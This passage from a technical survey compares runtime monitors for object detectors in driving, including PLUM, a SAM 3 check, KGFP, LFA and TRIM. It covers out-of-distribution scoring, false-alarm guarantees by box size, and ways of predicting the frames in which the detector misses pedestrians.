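| Small box | Small box | 12 and 10 | 92.1% |
| Large box | Large box | 2 and 0 | 92.1% |
| Small box | Large box | 12 and 0 | about 100% |
| Large box | Small box | 2 and 10 | about 0% |

The four combinations are equally common, so the AUROC is their average, 71%. If the monitor compares each box only with boxes of its own size, only the first two rows remain and the AUROC is 92%.

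A single threshold that keeps 95% of all known objects has to be about 11.3. It flags 10% of the known objects in small boxes and none in large ones. It catches 76% of the unknown objects in small boxes but none in large boxes, where their average score is 2, so it catches 38% overall. With one threshold per size, the monitor flags 5% of known objects and catches 64% of unknown objects in each size. On a road, the large boxes in which the single threshold misses every unknown object usually belong to the nearest objects.

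### How PLUM scores a box

1. PLUM takes features from the last stage of the backbone, the part of the detector that turns the image into features before the layers built specifically for the listed classes. With a ResNet-50, each position in the image has 2,048 values.
2. It lays a 7 × 7 grid over the box, averages the features of the 49 cells and scales the result to length 1. The averaging discards where in the box the object sits.
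3. It computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. The averages come from the detector's own detections on training images, grouped by predicted class, so nobody has to label anything. With 2,048 features, the covariance matrix is too noisy to invert safely, and PLUM blends it with a multiple of the identity matrix.
4. It assigns the box to one of eight groups, according to four levels of size and whether the box touches the edge of the image. The size is the square root of the box's area in the image as the network receives it, and the levels change at 112, 224 and 448 pixels.
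5. Within each group, it fits a straight line that predicts the score from the logarithm of the box's area, and subtracts the prediction. This removes what remains of the effect of size.
6. It ranks the result among n reference boxes from the same group. These also come from training images, but not from those used for the averages or the lines.

After step 3, PLUM reverses the sign of the distance, so that a low score means an unusual box. The final value is

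u = (1 + number of reference boxes that score no higher) / (n + 1)

A value of 0.05 or less means the box is among the most unusual 5% of its group. The giraffe that the detector called a horse had a value of 0.002, whereas a real horse had 0.92.

Combining a change of layer with ranking by group improved AUROC by more than the sum of their separate gains. With PASCAL-VOC as the ID dataset, the plain distance had an average AUROC of 58.5% when it used one of the last layers before the class probabilities. Using the end of the backbone instead raised this to 74.2%. Ranking by group at the original layer gave 65.0%, and making both changes gave 93.0%.

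Lee and colleagues attribute the effect of the layer to what training preserves. The later layers are trained to separate the listed classes from one another and from background. That task doesn't require information that distinguishes a giraffe from a horse, and ranking cannot restore this information once it is lost.

### Results on the four pairs of datasets

The table gives AUROC followed by FPR95, as Lee and colleagues measured or collected them for a Faster R-CNN. VOS uses its own retrained version of the detector.

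| Score | PASCAL-VOC and COCO | PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages | BDD100K and COCO | BDD100K and OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 83.2 / 72.0 | 81.4 / 74.6 | 75.9 / 80.8 | 77.1 / 79.0 |
| Energy | 83.6 / 57.4 | 82.6 / 59.7 | 77.5 / 60.0 | 79.2 / 56.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.0 / 96.9 | 55.4 / 97.6 | 88.1 / 57.0 | 87.1 / 59.5 |
| VOS | 89.6 / 46.4 | 85.7 / 54.4 | 86.5 / 45.9 | 88.7 / 37.0 |
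| SAFE | 78.6 / 51.1 | 90.7 / 24.0 | 92.0 / 23.9 | 95.3 / 14.0 |
| PLUM | 91.5 / 44.2 | 94.5 / 29.3 | 95.1 / 24.4 | 97.5 / 13.9 |

PLUM has the highest AUROC on every pair. Its largest improvement is over the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on PASCAL-VOC, where that distance performed close to guessing. The 94.5% for PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages deserves less weight than the other results, because on that pair PLUM also separated boxes that were supposed to be empty.

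Even the best results leave many errors. With PASCAL-VOC and COCO, a threshold that keeps 95% of detections on ID images also keeps 44% of those on OOD images. Unknown objects in small boxes are also harder to recognize as unknown. For the same pair of datasets, PLUM's AUROC was 84.8% for the smallest boxes away from the edge and 94.2% for boxes two levels larger. An unknown object is therefore more likely to pass the check when it is far away and appears small, which is when a car would have the most time to react.

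With Deformable DETR as the detector, PLUM led on three of the four pairs. On the fourth, PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages, SAFE scored 97.5% and PLUM 95.1%. On BDD100K, the ranking lowered the average AUROC from 95.8% to 94.4%. The plain distance had benefited from the large share of OOD boxes at the edge of the image, and PLUM loses that advantage because it compares edge boxes only with each other. The loss is probably worth accepting, because on a real road pedestrians and unknown objects can both enter from the side of the picture.

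### False alarms by size, and what the guarantee assumes

Lee and colleagues also measured how evenly false alarms were spread across groups. They used the same backbone distance and flagged the lowest 5%, changing only which boxes each box was compared with. For the Faster R-CNN, the table gives the lowest and highest share of known objects flagged in any group.

| Comparison | PASCAL-VOC | BDD100K |
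|---|---|---|
| With all boxes | 0.05% to 20.1% | 0% to 36.6% |
| With boxes of the same size level | 2.5% to 6.3% | 3.4% to 36.2% |
| PLUM (same size level and edge contact, with the line) | 0.8% to 7.5% | 2.6% to 5.8% |

On BDD100K, comparing boxes only with others of similar size barely helps the worst group, small boxes at the edge of the image. Also accounting for whether a box touches the edge solves most of the problem. These boxes might include a pedestrian just coming into a car's view, so a monitor that rejected a third of them would be worse than its overall false-alarm rate of 5% suggests.

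PLUM guarantees that at most 5% of known objects in each group are flagged at the 5% level. Suppose a group has 99 reference boxes and a new box contains a known object. If the new box is exchangeable with the others, meaning that any ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely, its score has a 5% chance of being among the five lowest. PLUM flags the box only in that case. No other assumption about the scores is needed. They don't have to follow a bell curve or even be good at recognizing unknown objects.

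However, exchangeability is a strong assumption, because the reference boxes come from the detector's training images, and the network may represent those objects more neatly than new ones. Lee and colleagues checked this on validation images and found that PLUM flagged 4.9% of known objects on PASCAL-VOC and 5.0% on BDD100K. No group exceeded the range expected by chance, so the training images were an acceptable substitute for new ones here.

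But the validation images came from the same datasets as the training images. Fog, a new camera or a different city could make every known car look unusual compared with the reference boxes, and the guarantee would no longer apply. Boxes in the same image also depend on each other. If low sun makes one parked car look strange, it probably does the same to the whole row, so false alarms may occur in clusters even if their rate averages 5% over a year.

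The number of reference boxes limits how low the monitor's false-alarm level can usefully be set. On BDD100K, the group of largest boxes away from the edge has only 68 references, so the lowest possible value of u is 1/69, or 1.4%. At a 1% level, the monitor can never flag anything in that group. An engineer who wants so few false alarms has to collect more reference boxes for that group.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how many unknown objects the monitor catches. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, both a single threshold and PLUM accept a zebra because it closely resembles a horse. In others, PLUM flags zebras in large boxes that the single threshold accepted. The ranking helps in these cases because it stops comparing large boxes with small ones. It can't help if the zebra's features are closer to the average horse than those of many real horses in boxes of the same size, because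 any threshold low enough to accept those horses also accepts the zebra.

### Asking a vision-language model

Other monitors use a much larger model to check whether the contents of the box match the predicted class. The larger model's training images and text cover far more classes than the detector's list, so it can usually recognize an elephant even if the detector has no elephant class.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes RONIN, a method that removes a detected object from the image and uses an image generator to fill the gap with an object of the predicted class. If the detector labelled an elephant as a cow, the generator produces a cow, which looks quite different from the original. RONIN then uses CLIP to compare the original object, the generated object and the class name.

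*RUNA* (2025) compares the class name with features of both the object and the whole image, without using an image generator. It is first fine-tuned on a few examples of the known classes. *UNI-OOD* builds on this by modelling the object and its background separately to use the relation between them. For example, if a detector labels an elephant in a savannah as a cow, the savannah might be part of the reason to doubt the label.

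The fourth method is the SAM 3 check by Görnhardt and colleagues, which accepts a box only if SAM 3 finds the predicted class in the same place. The next table gives the AUROC and FPR95 they report, with PLUM's results for Deformable DETR in the last row.

| Monitor | PASCAL-VOC and COCO | PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages | BDD100K and COCO | BDD100K and OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RONIN | 92.3 / 25.4 | 93.1 / 18.9 | 92.9 / 26.0 | 91.9 / 23.3 |
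| *RUNA* | 92.5 / 30.7 | 93.6 / 26.1 | 93.9 / 16.9 | 96.8 / 10.0 |
| *UNI-OOD* | 95.1 / 22.2 | 96.3 / 14.3 | 95.9 / 11.3 | 98.5 / 3.7 |
| SAM 3 check | 97.5 / 6.6 | 94.6 / 16.5 | 98.5 / 4.6 | 98.4 / 5.0 |
| PLUM | 90.7 / 43.2 | 95.1 / 25.6 | 93.0 / 37.3 | 95.8 / 19.3 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, partly because the results for RONIN and the SAM 3 check come from only the first 200 or 400 images of each dataset. On the full BDD100K test, the SAM 3 check did about as well as on the subset, with an FPR95 of 5.3% for COCO and 3.3% for OpenImages, so its large lead over PLUM on that dataset is probably real.

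Some of the SAM 3 check's lead may still come from the benchmark. Accepting a box whenever SAM 3 finds the predicted class anywhere in the image lowers FPR95 from 4.6% to 2.0% on BDD100K and COCO. Like the lower overlap threshold discussed earlier, this helps only because known and unknown objects don't share an image in the benchmark.

Görnhardt and colleagues therefore ran a second test on ordinary COCO photographs, which contain both ID and OOD objects. They used a detector trained on PASCAL-VOC and counted a detection as ID if it matched a labelled object of the predicted class, and as OOD if it matched an object of a class outside the detector's list. They excluded all other detections. The SAM 3 check had an AUROC of 94.1% and an FPR95 of 16.2%, compared with 81.7% and 51.2% for RONIN. Its FPR95 was more than twice the 6.6% on the standard test, but the second test is more useful to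 anyone planning to deploy the check. Accepting the class anywhere in the image raised the FPR95 to 20.6%.

This monitor also did worse on small objects, with an FPR95 of 21.7% compared with 3.7% for large ones on PASCAL-VOC and COCO. RONIN's AUROC on small objects was 51.1%, close to chance.

#### Errors that the SAM 3 check also catches

Görnhardt and colleagues examined the 5% of detections on PASCAL-VOC images that their monitor rejected when set to keep 95%. The benchmark counts all of these as false alarms, but in 4.73 of the 5 percentage points the detector had assigned the wrong class or drawn a box where there was no object. The other 0.27 points were real objects that SAM 3 had failed to confirm, such as an armchair that it did not recognize as a "chair".

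This is an advantage over a distance score, which gives no basis for rejecting a bus that the detector calls a car. But the analysis doesn't show that the monitor catches most of the detector's mistakes, because it doesn't count the mistakes among the boxes that SAM 3 accepted.

The monitor barely responds to badly placed boxes. When Görnhardt and colleagues randomly shifted each corner of the detector's boxes by up to a quarter of the box's width and height, the AUROC stayed at 97.5%. They present this as robustness, which it is if the task is to recognize unknown objects, but it is a weakness if the task is to check box placement. A box around a pedestrian's legs can easily overlap SAM 3's box by the required 0.2. A separate check could compare the two boxes under a stricter overlap rule.

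The zebra problem also affects this method. The detector labeled a pineapple as a potted plant, and SAM 3, when prompted with "potted plant", found one in the same place. A larger model confuses fewer kinds of objects with a known class, but it can still confuse some.

#### The cost of a second model

The SAM 3 check took about 0.1 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. Encoding the image took 63 milliseconds, and searching it for one class took another 36 milliseconds, or 53 for three classes. The fastest version of RONIN took 0.48 seconds. PLUM uses features the detector has already computed, so it doesn't need a second network or a second pass over the image.

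At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in 0.1 seconds. That is tolerable if the car can start braking before the check finishes, but its processor must also run other tasks. Görnhardt and colleagues suggest checking at most three classes per image, starting with those in which the detector is least confident, and accepting all other detections unchecked. This saves little time, since encoding the image takes most of it, and in a busy scene it leaves the detector's most confident mistakes unchecked.

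### Checking size, position and consistency over time

A monitor can also check whether a box makes physical sense, without examining what is inside it. Suppose a camera is mounted 1.5 metres above a flat road. If the bottom of a box is b pixels below the horizon and the box is h pixels high, the object standing there has a real height of

H = 1.5 × h / b metres

A detector reports a person in a box 30 pixels high, with its bottom edge 90 pixels below the horizon. The object is then 1.5 × 30 / 90 = 0.5 metres tall, which is too short for a standing person and about right for a traffic cone. The rule needs no training data, and an engineer can easily explain why it raised an alarm.

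The check fails when its assumptions don't hold. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at the same distance fills a box 102 pixels high. If a parked car hides the lower 70 pixels, the visible part is 32 pixels high and ends 20 pixels below the horizon, and the formula gives a height of 2.4 metres. The monitor would then reject a real pedestrian just as he is about to step out from behind the car. Hills cause similar errors. The check also accepts an unknown object of human height.

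Checking whether a detection persists across frames helps filter out boxes drawn where there is no object. Suppose a shadow produces a false "person" in 20% of frames, independently each time, and the detector finds a real pedestrian in 80%. A monitor that accepts only what appears in at least three of five frames will accept the shadow 6% of the time and the pedestrian 94% of the time. At ten frames per second, this check delays acceptance by at least 0.2 seconds after the first detection, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

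Real errors are rarely independent between frames. A bike rack that looks like a person in one frame will probably look like one in the next, so the rule does little against open-set errors. Both checks need little enough computation to run alongside an OOD score, and they catch different mistakes, but neither can replace it.

| Error | Distance score such as PLUM | SAM 3 check | Size and position | Consistency over time |
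|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown object reported as known | Often, unless it resembles a known class | Often, unless it resembles the predicted class | Only if its size is implausible | Rarely |
| Known object with the wrong class | No, unless it also compares the nearest class with the prediction | Often | Only if the two classes differ in size | Only if the class keeps changing |
| Badly placed box | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Only if the box jumps |
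| Box on nothing | Unclear | Often | Sometimes | Often, if the error flickers |

The entries for the last two columns follow from how the rules work and not from a test.

### Training the detector not to draw the box

Wu and colleagues argue that better scores and thresholds bring only small gains, and that engineers should change the detector instead. They create images of unknown objects that resemble the known classes, and fine-tune the detector to give those objects low objectness so that it treats them as background. For a YOLO model on BDD100K, fine-tuning cut false detections caused by unknown objects by 91%. The method also works on Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, and it needs no separate monitor when the detector is in use.

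This is clearly an improvement for a traffic sign reported as a person, but it is harder to judge for an obstacle. Suppose the original detector reports 100 unknown objects as known ones. After a 91% reduction, nine errors remain and the other 91 objects have no box. A monitor with PLUM's FPR95 of 24% on BDD100K and COCO would leave 24 errors but keep the other 76 boxes, marked as doubtful. The two figures come from different detectors and tests, so they don't show which approach is better overall. However, the lower error count can come with less information about what is on the road.

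If a detector mistakes a deer for a person, the car still correctly brakes. After fine-tuning, the detector may no longer report the deer, and if no other sensor finds it, the car will not brake. In the test, this would count as one fewer error. Anyone who adopts the method for a vehicle should therefore count separately the suppressed objects that the vehicle could hit, and check that radar, LiDAR or a general obstacle detector still reports them.

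Fine-tuning could also make the detector miss known objects. The artificial examples are designed to resemble the known classes because such lookalikes cause errors. A detector that learns to ignore things that look almost like people might also ignore people who look unusual, such as the pedestrian in a costume. These people are rare, so missing them might barely change overall average precision. A fairer test would compare recall on corner cases before and after fine-tuning, at the same confidence threshold.

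### What to do with a flagged box

A flag only matters if the system does something with it. The simplest response is to drop the box. The system can also keep it and relabel it as an unknown obstacle, or slow down until it has a better view. The right choice depends on what the box really covers, which the monitor doesn't know:

| What the flagged box covers | Drop the box | Relabel it as an unknown obstacle | Slow down |
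|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian, flagged by mistake | The car may hit him | The car avoids him but may not expect him to start walking | Short delay |
| A deer in the lane, reported as a person | The car may hit it | The car avoids it | More time to brake |
| A traffic cone beside the lane, reported as a person | Little harm | Little harm | Short delay |
| A shadow in the lane, reported as a person | Correct | The car may brake hard for nothing | Short delay |

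Dropping a flagged box is dangerous whenever the object could be in the vehicle's path, partly because the monitor raises false alarms. A monitor that flags 5% of known objects will, on average, flag one real car or pedestrian in each frame where the detector reports 20 known objects. Most of its flags may then be false alarms, as they are for PLUM on BDD100K and COCO.

The other reason, which applies even when the flag is right, is that a detection's position is worth keeping when its class is wrong. An open-set error has the wrong class, but its box usually contains something. In the cut-out tests by Diet and colleagues, boxes around unknown objects were nearly as accurate as other boxes.

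Relabelling a detection as an unknown obstacle keeps its position but can hide how it is likely to move. A planner may predict that a pedestrian will step into the road but treat an unknown obstacle as stationary. A safer label would be "unknown, possibly a person", with the planner preparing for the worse of the two possibilities. Relabelling also turns a shadow into an obstacle, and braking hard for a shadow can cause a rear-end collision. Radar or LiDAR can help here, because a shadow has no solid surface to reflect the signal.

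Slowing down is useful while the evidence is unclear because it shortens the stopping distance. With a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 5 metres from 30 km/h, not counting reaction time. But if there were a flag in every frame and the car slowed down for each one, it would hardly move. It should react only to flagged objects that are in its path or could enter it, and perhaps only when the same object has been flagged more than once.

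Discarding a flagged detection is often fine outside vehicles. If a city uses a camera to count cyclists, a bike rack reported as a cyclist adds to the count every time, and removing it makes the total more accurate. This will also remove a few real cyclists, but the city can estimate the share removed from labelled images and correct for it. A car cannot make up for missing one pedestrian by detecting others correctly.

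## Catching missed objects

A monitor that scores detections, such as PLUM, can score only what the detector reports. In the street photograph from the first section, it could score the four detections but not the two missed pedestrians. If the detector had found nobody, it would have returned an empty list, as it would for an empty street.

*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) explains that detectors attach a confidence to each box but give no probability that the area outside the boxes is free of obstacles. The paper proposes a detector that treats the centres of objects as random points and learns how likely they are to occur in each place. In the simplest model of this kind, a Poisson process, a region where the model expects Λ objects on average is empty with probability

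P(empty) = exp(−Λ)

If the model predicts an average of 0.02 objects in the lane ahead, the probability that the lane is empty is 98%. If a parked van blocks part of the view and the predicted average rises to 0.3, the probability falls to 74%. This is a reason for the car to slow down, even though the detector has found no object in the lane.

Such a model learns from annotated boxes, so it may still treat a road with an unlabelled deer as empty. The detector misses both the deer and the half-hidden pedestrian, but catching them requires different methods. Engineers can collect thousands of missed objects like the pedestrian by comparing the detector's output with annotations, but most driving datasets have no labels for ignored unknowns like the deer.

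### Five ways to lose a known object

Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced missed objects back through Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet to find the step at which each object was lost. RetinaNet is a one-stage detector that treats every anchor as a proposal. In the table, a box "covers" an object if their IoU is at least 0.5, and the confidence threshold is 0.3. The last two columns give each mechanism's share of the misses on COCO.

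| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal process | No proposal covers the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Regressor | A proposal covers the object, but the detector's adjustment moves the box off it | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Background classification | A box covers the object, but no listed class scores above the threshold | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Interclass classification | A box covers the object, but only a wrong class scores above the threshold | 12.2% | 9.5% |
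| Classifier calibration | A correct box exists, but NMS deletes it in favour of a higher-scoring one | 7.1% | 6.6% |

The half-hidden pedestrian in the street photograph counts as a case of background classification because his best box scored 0.31, below the threshold of 0.5. With Miller and colleagues' threshold of 0.3, the detector would have found him. The pedestrian whose box NMS removed would count as a calibration failure, although the real cause was that two people were walking close together. DETR has no NMS step, so it cannot miss him in this way.

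This analysis needs annotated objects, so it can explain past misses but cannot serve as a monitor. It does show how many misses a monitor that only examines boxes could catch. Miller and colleagues sorted the same misses by what was in the output and found that 47% of Faster R-CNN's and 52% of RetinaNet's had no misplaced or misclassified box that could account for them. The rest had such a box, which a monitor for single detections could in principle flag.

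The causes of missed objects vary with the conditions. In pictures of objects that a person had rotated in front of a robot, confusion between classes became the main cause, and its share of Faster R-CNN's misses was 44 percentage points higher than on COCO. In images from robots exploring underground, classifying objects as background caused 83% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 95% of RetinaNet's.

Miller and colleagues suggest that a region with high objectness but no detection might contain a missed object, because whenever Faster R-CNN misclassified an object as background, its first stage had already proposed a box there. That pattern is largely true by definition, since an object counts as misclassified as background only if some box covered it. The first stage also passes on about 1,000 proposals per image, and most of them cover nothing of interest, so a monitor would still need a way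 to pick out the few that contain missed objects.

### Training a monitor on the detector's own misses

Instead of looking for a particular mechanism, engineers can train a second network to recognize the frames in which the detector tends to miss something. Most such monitors follow the same procedure:

1. Run the finished detector on annotated images, without changing its weights.
2. Match its detections to the labelled objects. Label the frame 1 if at least one known object has no match, and 0 otherwise. False detections do not affect the label.
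3. Record the activations, which are the values that the detector's inner layers compute for the frame. Compress them, for example by averaging each feature over the whole image.
4. Train a small network to predict the label from the compressed activations.
5. In use, raise an alarm when the predicted probability of a miss exceeds a threshold.

The result is one number per frame. It doesn't indicate where the missed object is, or whether there are several.

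A detector misses fewer objects in the images it was trained on, so Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, train their monitor on separate images. Zimmermann and colleagues train theirs on the COCO training photographs, which their YOLOv8 detector was also trained on. They set the monitor's threshold using a tenth of those photographs, so its false-alarm rate on new photographs could differ from the intended 5%.

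### Why average precision can hide a missed pedestrian

Earlier monitors predicted an overall measure of the detector's performance. *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) used the detector's internal features to predict when the mean average precision for a single frame would fall below a critical threshold. The system could then raise an alarm and decline to use the detections.

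In *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020), the same researchers replaced the single frame with a sliding window of ten frames, because they had found that a tiny change in viewpoint could change mAP considerably from one frame to the next, which would cause needless alarms. They used two classes, vehicles and pedestrians, and a critical threshold of 0.4.

Suppose a frame shows ten cars and one pedestrian, and the detector finds every car, misses the pedestrian and makes no false detections. Average precision is 1 for vehicles and 0 for pedestrians, so mAP is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. A monitor that predicted mAP perfectly would still raise no alarm. If there are four pedestrians and the detector misses one, average precision for pedestrians is 0.75 and mAP is 0.875. A longer window does not help, because mAP is still 0.5 over ten frames with one pedestrian each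 if the detector misses the pedestrian every time.

Keser and Knoll criticize labels based on mAP for this reason and count any missed object as an error. Conversely, false detections can lower mAP even when the detector has missed nobody. Rahman and colleagues wanted a single measure of false detections, misses and badly placed boxes, and mAP is reasonable for that. But it is a poor choice for a monitor meant to protect each pedestrian.

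### KGFP

Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor, KGFP (Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction), combines the detector's activations with features from DINO. DINO is a foundation model, a large network trained on very broad data, in this case unlabeled images. It turns each image into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that describes the whole image.

KGFP first combines YOLOv8's features from three scales, intended for small, medium and large objects, and lets them draw on the DINO embedding. Two small networks then convert the detector's features and the DINO embedding into lists of 64 numbers, e₁ and e₂. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

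s = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

Training pushes the score towards 1 for photographs in which the detector found every person and towards −1 for those in which it missed someone. The monitor accepts a photograph if the score is above 0.843.

Zimmermann and colleagues argue that this design warns by default. Two random lists of 64 numbers are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 1/√64 = 0.125, positive or negative, so they would almost never pass the threshold. The argument is only partly convincing. The two networks do not produce random numbers for an unfamiliar picture, so how well they work on such pictures has to be tested.

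Among the ordinary COCO photographs that KGFP accepted at a false positive rate of 5%, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people, up from 64.3% without a monitor. A false positive here is a photograph that the monitor rejects even though the detector missed nobody. KGFP raises recall by rejecting photographs in which YOLOv8 did badly. It does not find the people YOLOv8 missed, and about one in six people in the accepted photographs remains undetected.

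A monitor can also score better on this measure by rejecting photographs of crowds. Suppose the detector finds the only person in one photograph and six of the nine people in another. Recall is 70%. If the monitor rejects the second photograph, recall rises to 100%, but the system loses six correct detections. A test report should therefore also state how many photographs and correct detections the monitor rejected.

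Zimmermann and colleagues then applied the same threshold to COCO-O, a set of unusual images in six styles or conditions. The table gives person recall among accepted images. Two OOD scores serve as comparisons. One is the distance to the fifth-nearest training image without a miss. The other, ViM, measures how much of an image's features the main patterns in those training images do not explain.

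| Images | No monitor | KGFP | Nearest neighbours | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% | 65.1% | 65.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% | 67.3% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 37.0% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% | 32.8% | 32.3% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 32.7% | 34.1% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.2% |

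KGFP has by far the highest recall on ordinary photographs, but its lead nearly disappears on COCO-O, where it averages 34.2%, compared with 32.8% for nearest neighbours. The OOD scores have higher recall than KGFP on sketches, and nearest neighbours also does on handmade objects. The paper concludes that KGFP has a recall of 85% on novel images as well, but its results contradict this. In the tattoo images that KGFP accepted, the detector missed 88% of the people. Rejecting all tattoo images would be safer than relying on the monitor to choose among them.

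Two comparisons with the same labels help show how much of KGFP's advantage on ordinary photographs comes from those labels alone. A network that used only the DINO embedding reached 69.1%, so the detector's own features are essential. Replacing the cosine with an ordinary classifier gave 83.7%, so comparing angles adds only 0.8 points. No variant combines the labels with the detector's features alone, so these comparisons don't isolate DINO's contribution. Measuring it would help in deciding whether to add DINO to a vehicle, where a second large network would have to process every frame.

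### LFA

Keser and Knoll's monitor, LFA (Layer Feature Attention), uses only the detector's own features. It averages the features over the image at each of the four stages of a ResNet-50 backbone. A small transformer, which learns how much weight to give each average, then combines the four to predict whether the detector missed a vehicle or a person.

Keser and Knoll tested the monitor on two driving datasets, with Faster R-CNN and DETR as detectors. The table gives AUROC, then the share of frames containing a missed object that the monitor failed to flag at its chosen threshold. The comparison monitors learned from the same labels but used only the last stage of the backbone or only the detector's confidence scores.

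| Dataset and detector | LFA | Last stage | Confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 91.2 / 21.0 | 89.1 / 6.0 | 85.4 / 18.1 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 84.2 / 19.9 | 79.3 / 19.9 | 73.5 / 31.3 |
| BDD100K, DETR | 80.5 / 13.2 | 77.4 / 33.3 | 79.8 / 41.9 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 71.6 / 3.1 | 69.7 / 4.2 | 70.1 / 16.5 |

LFA has the highest AUROC in every row. On BDD100K, which has more varied weather and lighting than KITTI, LFA is less than two points better than the confidence scores. For KITTI with Faster R-CNN, averaging the four stages with equal weights gave 82.0%, so about half of the improvement over the last stage comes from using more stages and the rest from learning the weights.

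The shares of unflagged frames are harder to compare because each monitor has its own threshold. The share for BDD100K and Faster R-CNN was only 3.1%, but the F1 score of 80.5% implies that about 31% of the flags were false alarms.

In the first row, LFA missed more of the frames that contained a miss than the last-stage monitor did. Keser and Knoll attribute this to DETR rarely making mistakes on KITTI, which leaves few such frames. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their own results. The last-stage monitor caught 94% of these frames with an F1 score of 95%, so about 96% of its flags were correct. If misses are the positive class, an AUROC of 89.1% is consistent with these figures only if at least 59% of the frames contained a miss.

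### TRIM

A pedestrian who walks behind a parked car disappears gradually, but a monitor that examines one frame at a time cannot detect the gradual change. *TRIM* tests whether a short sequence of frames gives better warnings, using LiDAR scans from the NuScenes driving dataset and the CenterPoint detector.

The label covers only a corridor in front of the car, 50 metres long and 11 metres wide. A frame contains a miss if a road user of any of eight kinds is in this corridor and no detection of a matching class is centred within 3 metres of it. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 (15%) contained a miss.

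The monitor summarizes every feature in each layer it uses by its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles over the scan. The best version uses two early layers with 128 and 256 features, which gives 5 × 384 = 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network takes these numbers from four frames, covering 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability that the detector missed an object in the latest frame.

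The four-frame version had an AUROC of 70.4%, compared with 68.6% for the one-frame version. To catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it had to flag 75.9% of the frames without one, down from 81.8% for the one-frame version. At 50% recall, this false-alarm rate was 23.9%, and at 99% recall, no version was much better than flagging every frame. *TRIM* therefore presents the monitor as a lightweight addition to other evidence, not as an alarm to rely on alone.

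The monitor can also predict future misses. A version that used more layers had an AUROC of 69.7% for misses half a second ahead and 68.7% for misses 1.5 seconds ahead. This may be partly because a detector that is missing a pedestrian now will often still be missing them a second later.

#### Why the confidence baseline did worse than chance

*TRIM* also tested a simple rule that flags a frame when the detector's highest confidence in that frame is low. Its AUROC was 43.6%, slightly worse than chance, likely because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest confidence.

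Suppose every object has a 20% chance of receiving a confidence above 0.9 and, separately, a 10% chance of being missed. For simplicity, treat all these events as independent:

| Objects in the frame | Chance that the highest confidence exceeds 0.9 | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 − 0.8² = 36% | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
| 10 | 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% | 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% |

The rule therefore rates the crowded frame as more reliable, although the detector is over three times as likely to have missed someone in it. Confidence worked better in Keser and Knoll's tests because their monitor was trained on the scores and could learn to recognize a crowded frame.

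The number of detections may therefore predict misses well by itself. None of these three studies compares its monitor with a simple count, so part of what the monitors have learned may just be how busy the scene is.

### Why the three results cannot be ranked

It would be a mistake to conclude from AUROCs of 92.9% and 70.4% that KGFP is a better monitor than TRIM, because they solve different problems:

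| | KGFP | LFA | TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Single everyday photographs | Single camera frames from cars | Four LiDAR scans from a car |
| Detector | YOLOv8 | Faster R-CNN or DETR | CenterPoint |
| Objects that count | People | Vehicles and people | Eight kinds of road user in the corridor ahead |
| Detection matches if | IoU is at least 0.5 | IoU is at least 0.5 | Centres are within 3 metres |
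| AUROC | 92.9% | 71.6% to 91.2% | 70.4% |

The range of results for LFA is the best evidence against ranking the methods. LFA gains almost 20 points when only the dataset and detector change, nearly as much as the gap between KGFP and TRIM.

The confidence threshold also affects how hard a miss is to recognize. Zimmermann and colleagues ignore detections with a confidence below 0.5, so a person detected at 0.4 counts as missed even though the detector's features clearly respond to that person. *TRIM* accepts detections down to 0.1, so its remaining misses are presumably objects that barely affected the activations, which makes them harder to predict. Comparing the three monitors would require running them on the same detector and frames, with the same definition of a miss.

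### Looking for body parts

A frame-level alarm does not give a planner a location to avoid. *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that does, using a second detector that finds heads, hands, feet and other body parts. If a body part lies mostly outside every detected person, the monitor reports a missed person there.

The comparison monitor used a second detector for whole people. A YOLOX detector missed at least one person in 3,221 of 11,691 COCO images. The second person detector flagged 20% of these images, while the body-part detector flagged 40% and raised false alarms on only 2.7% of the others. With Cascade R-CNN, another type of detector, the figures were 3% and 42%, respectively. Two detectors that learn the same task from similar data evidently tend to miss the same people. A pedestrian whose torso is hidden behind a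 car may still show a head and one hand, which a detector trained to find body parts can detect more easily.

The method would probably do less well in a crowd, where a missed pedestrian's hand may fall inside the box of a detected person next to them and raise no alarm. It also works only for classes with recognizable parts, and even for people it missed more than half of the failures.

### Giving ignored unknowns a class of their own

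Monitors trained on misses do not help with the deer, because their labels count only known objects.

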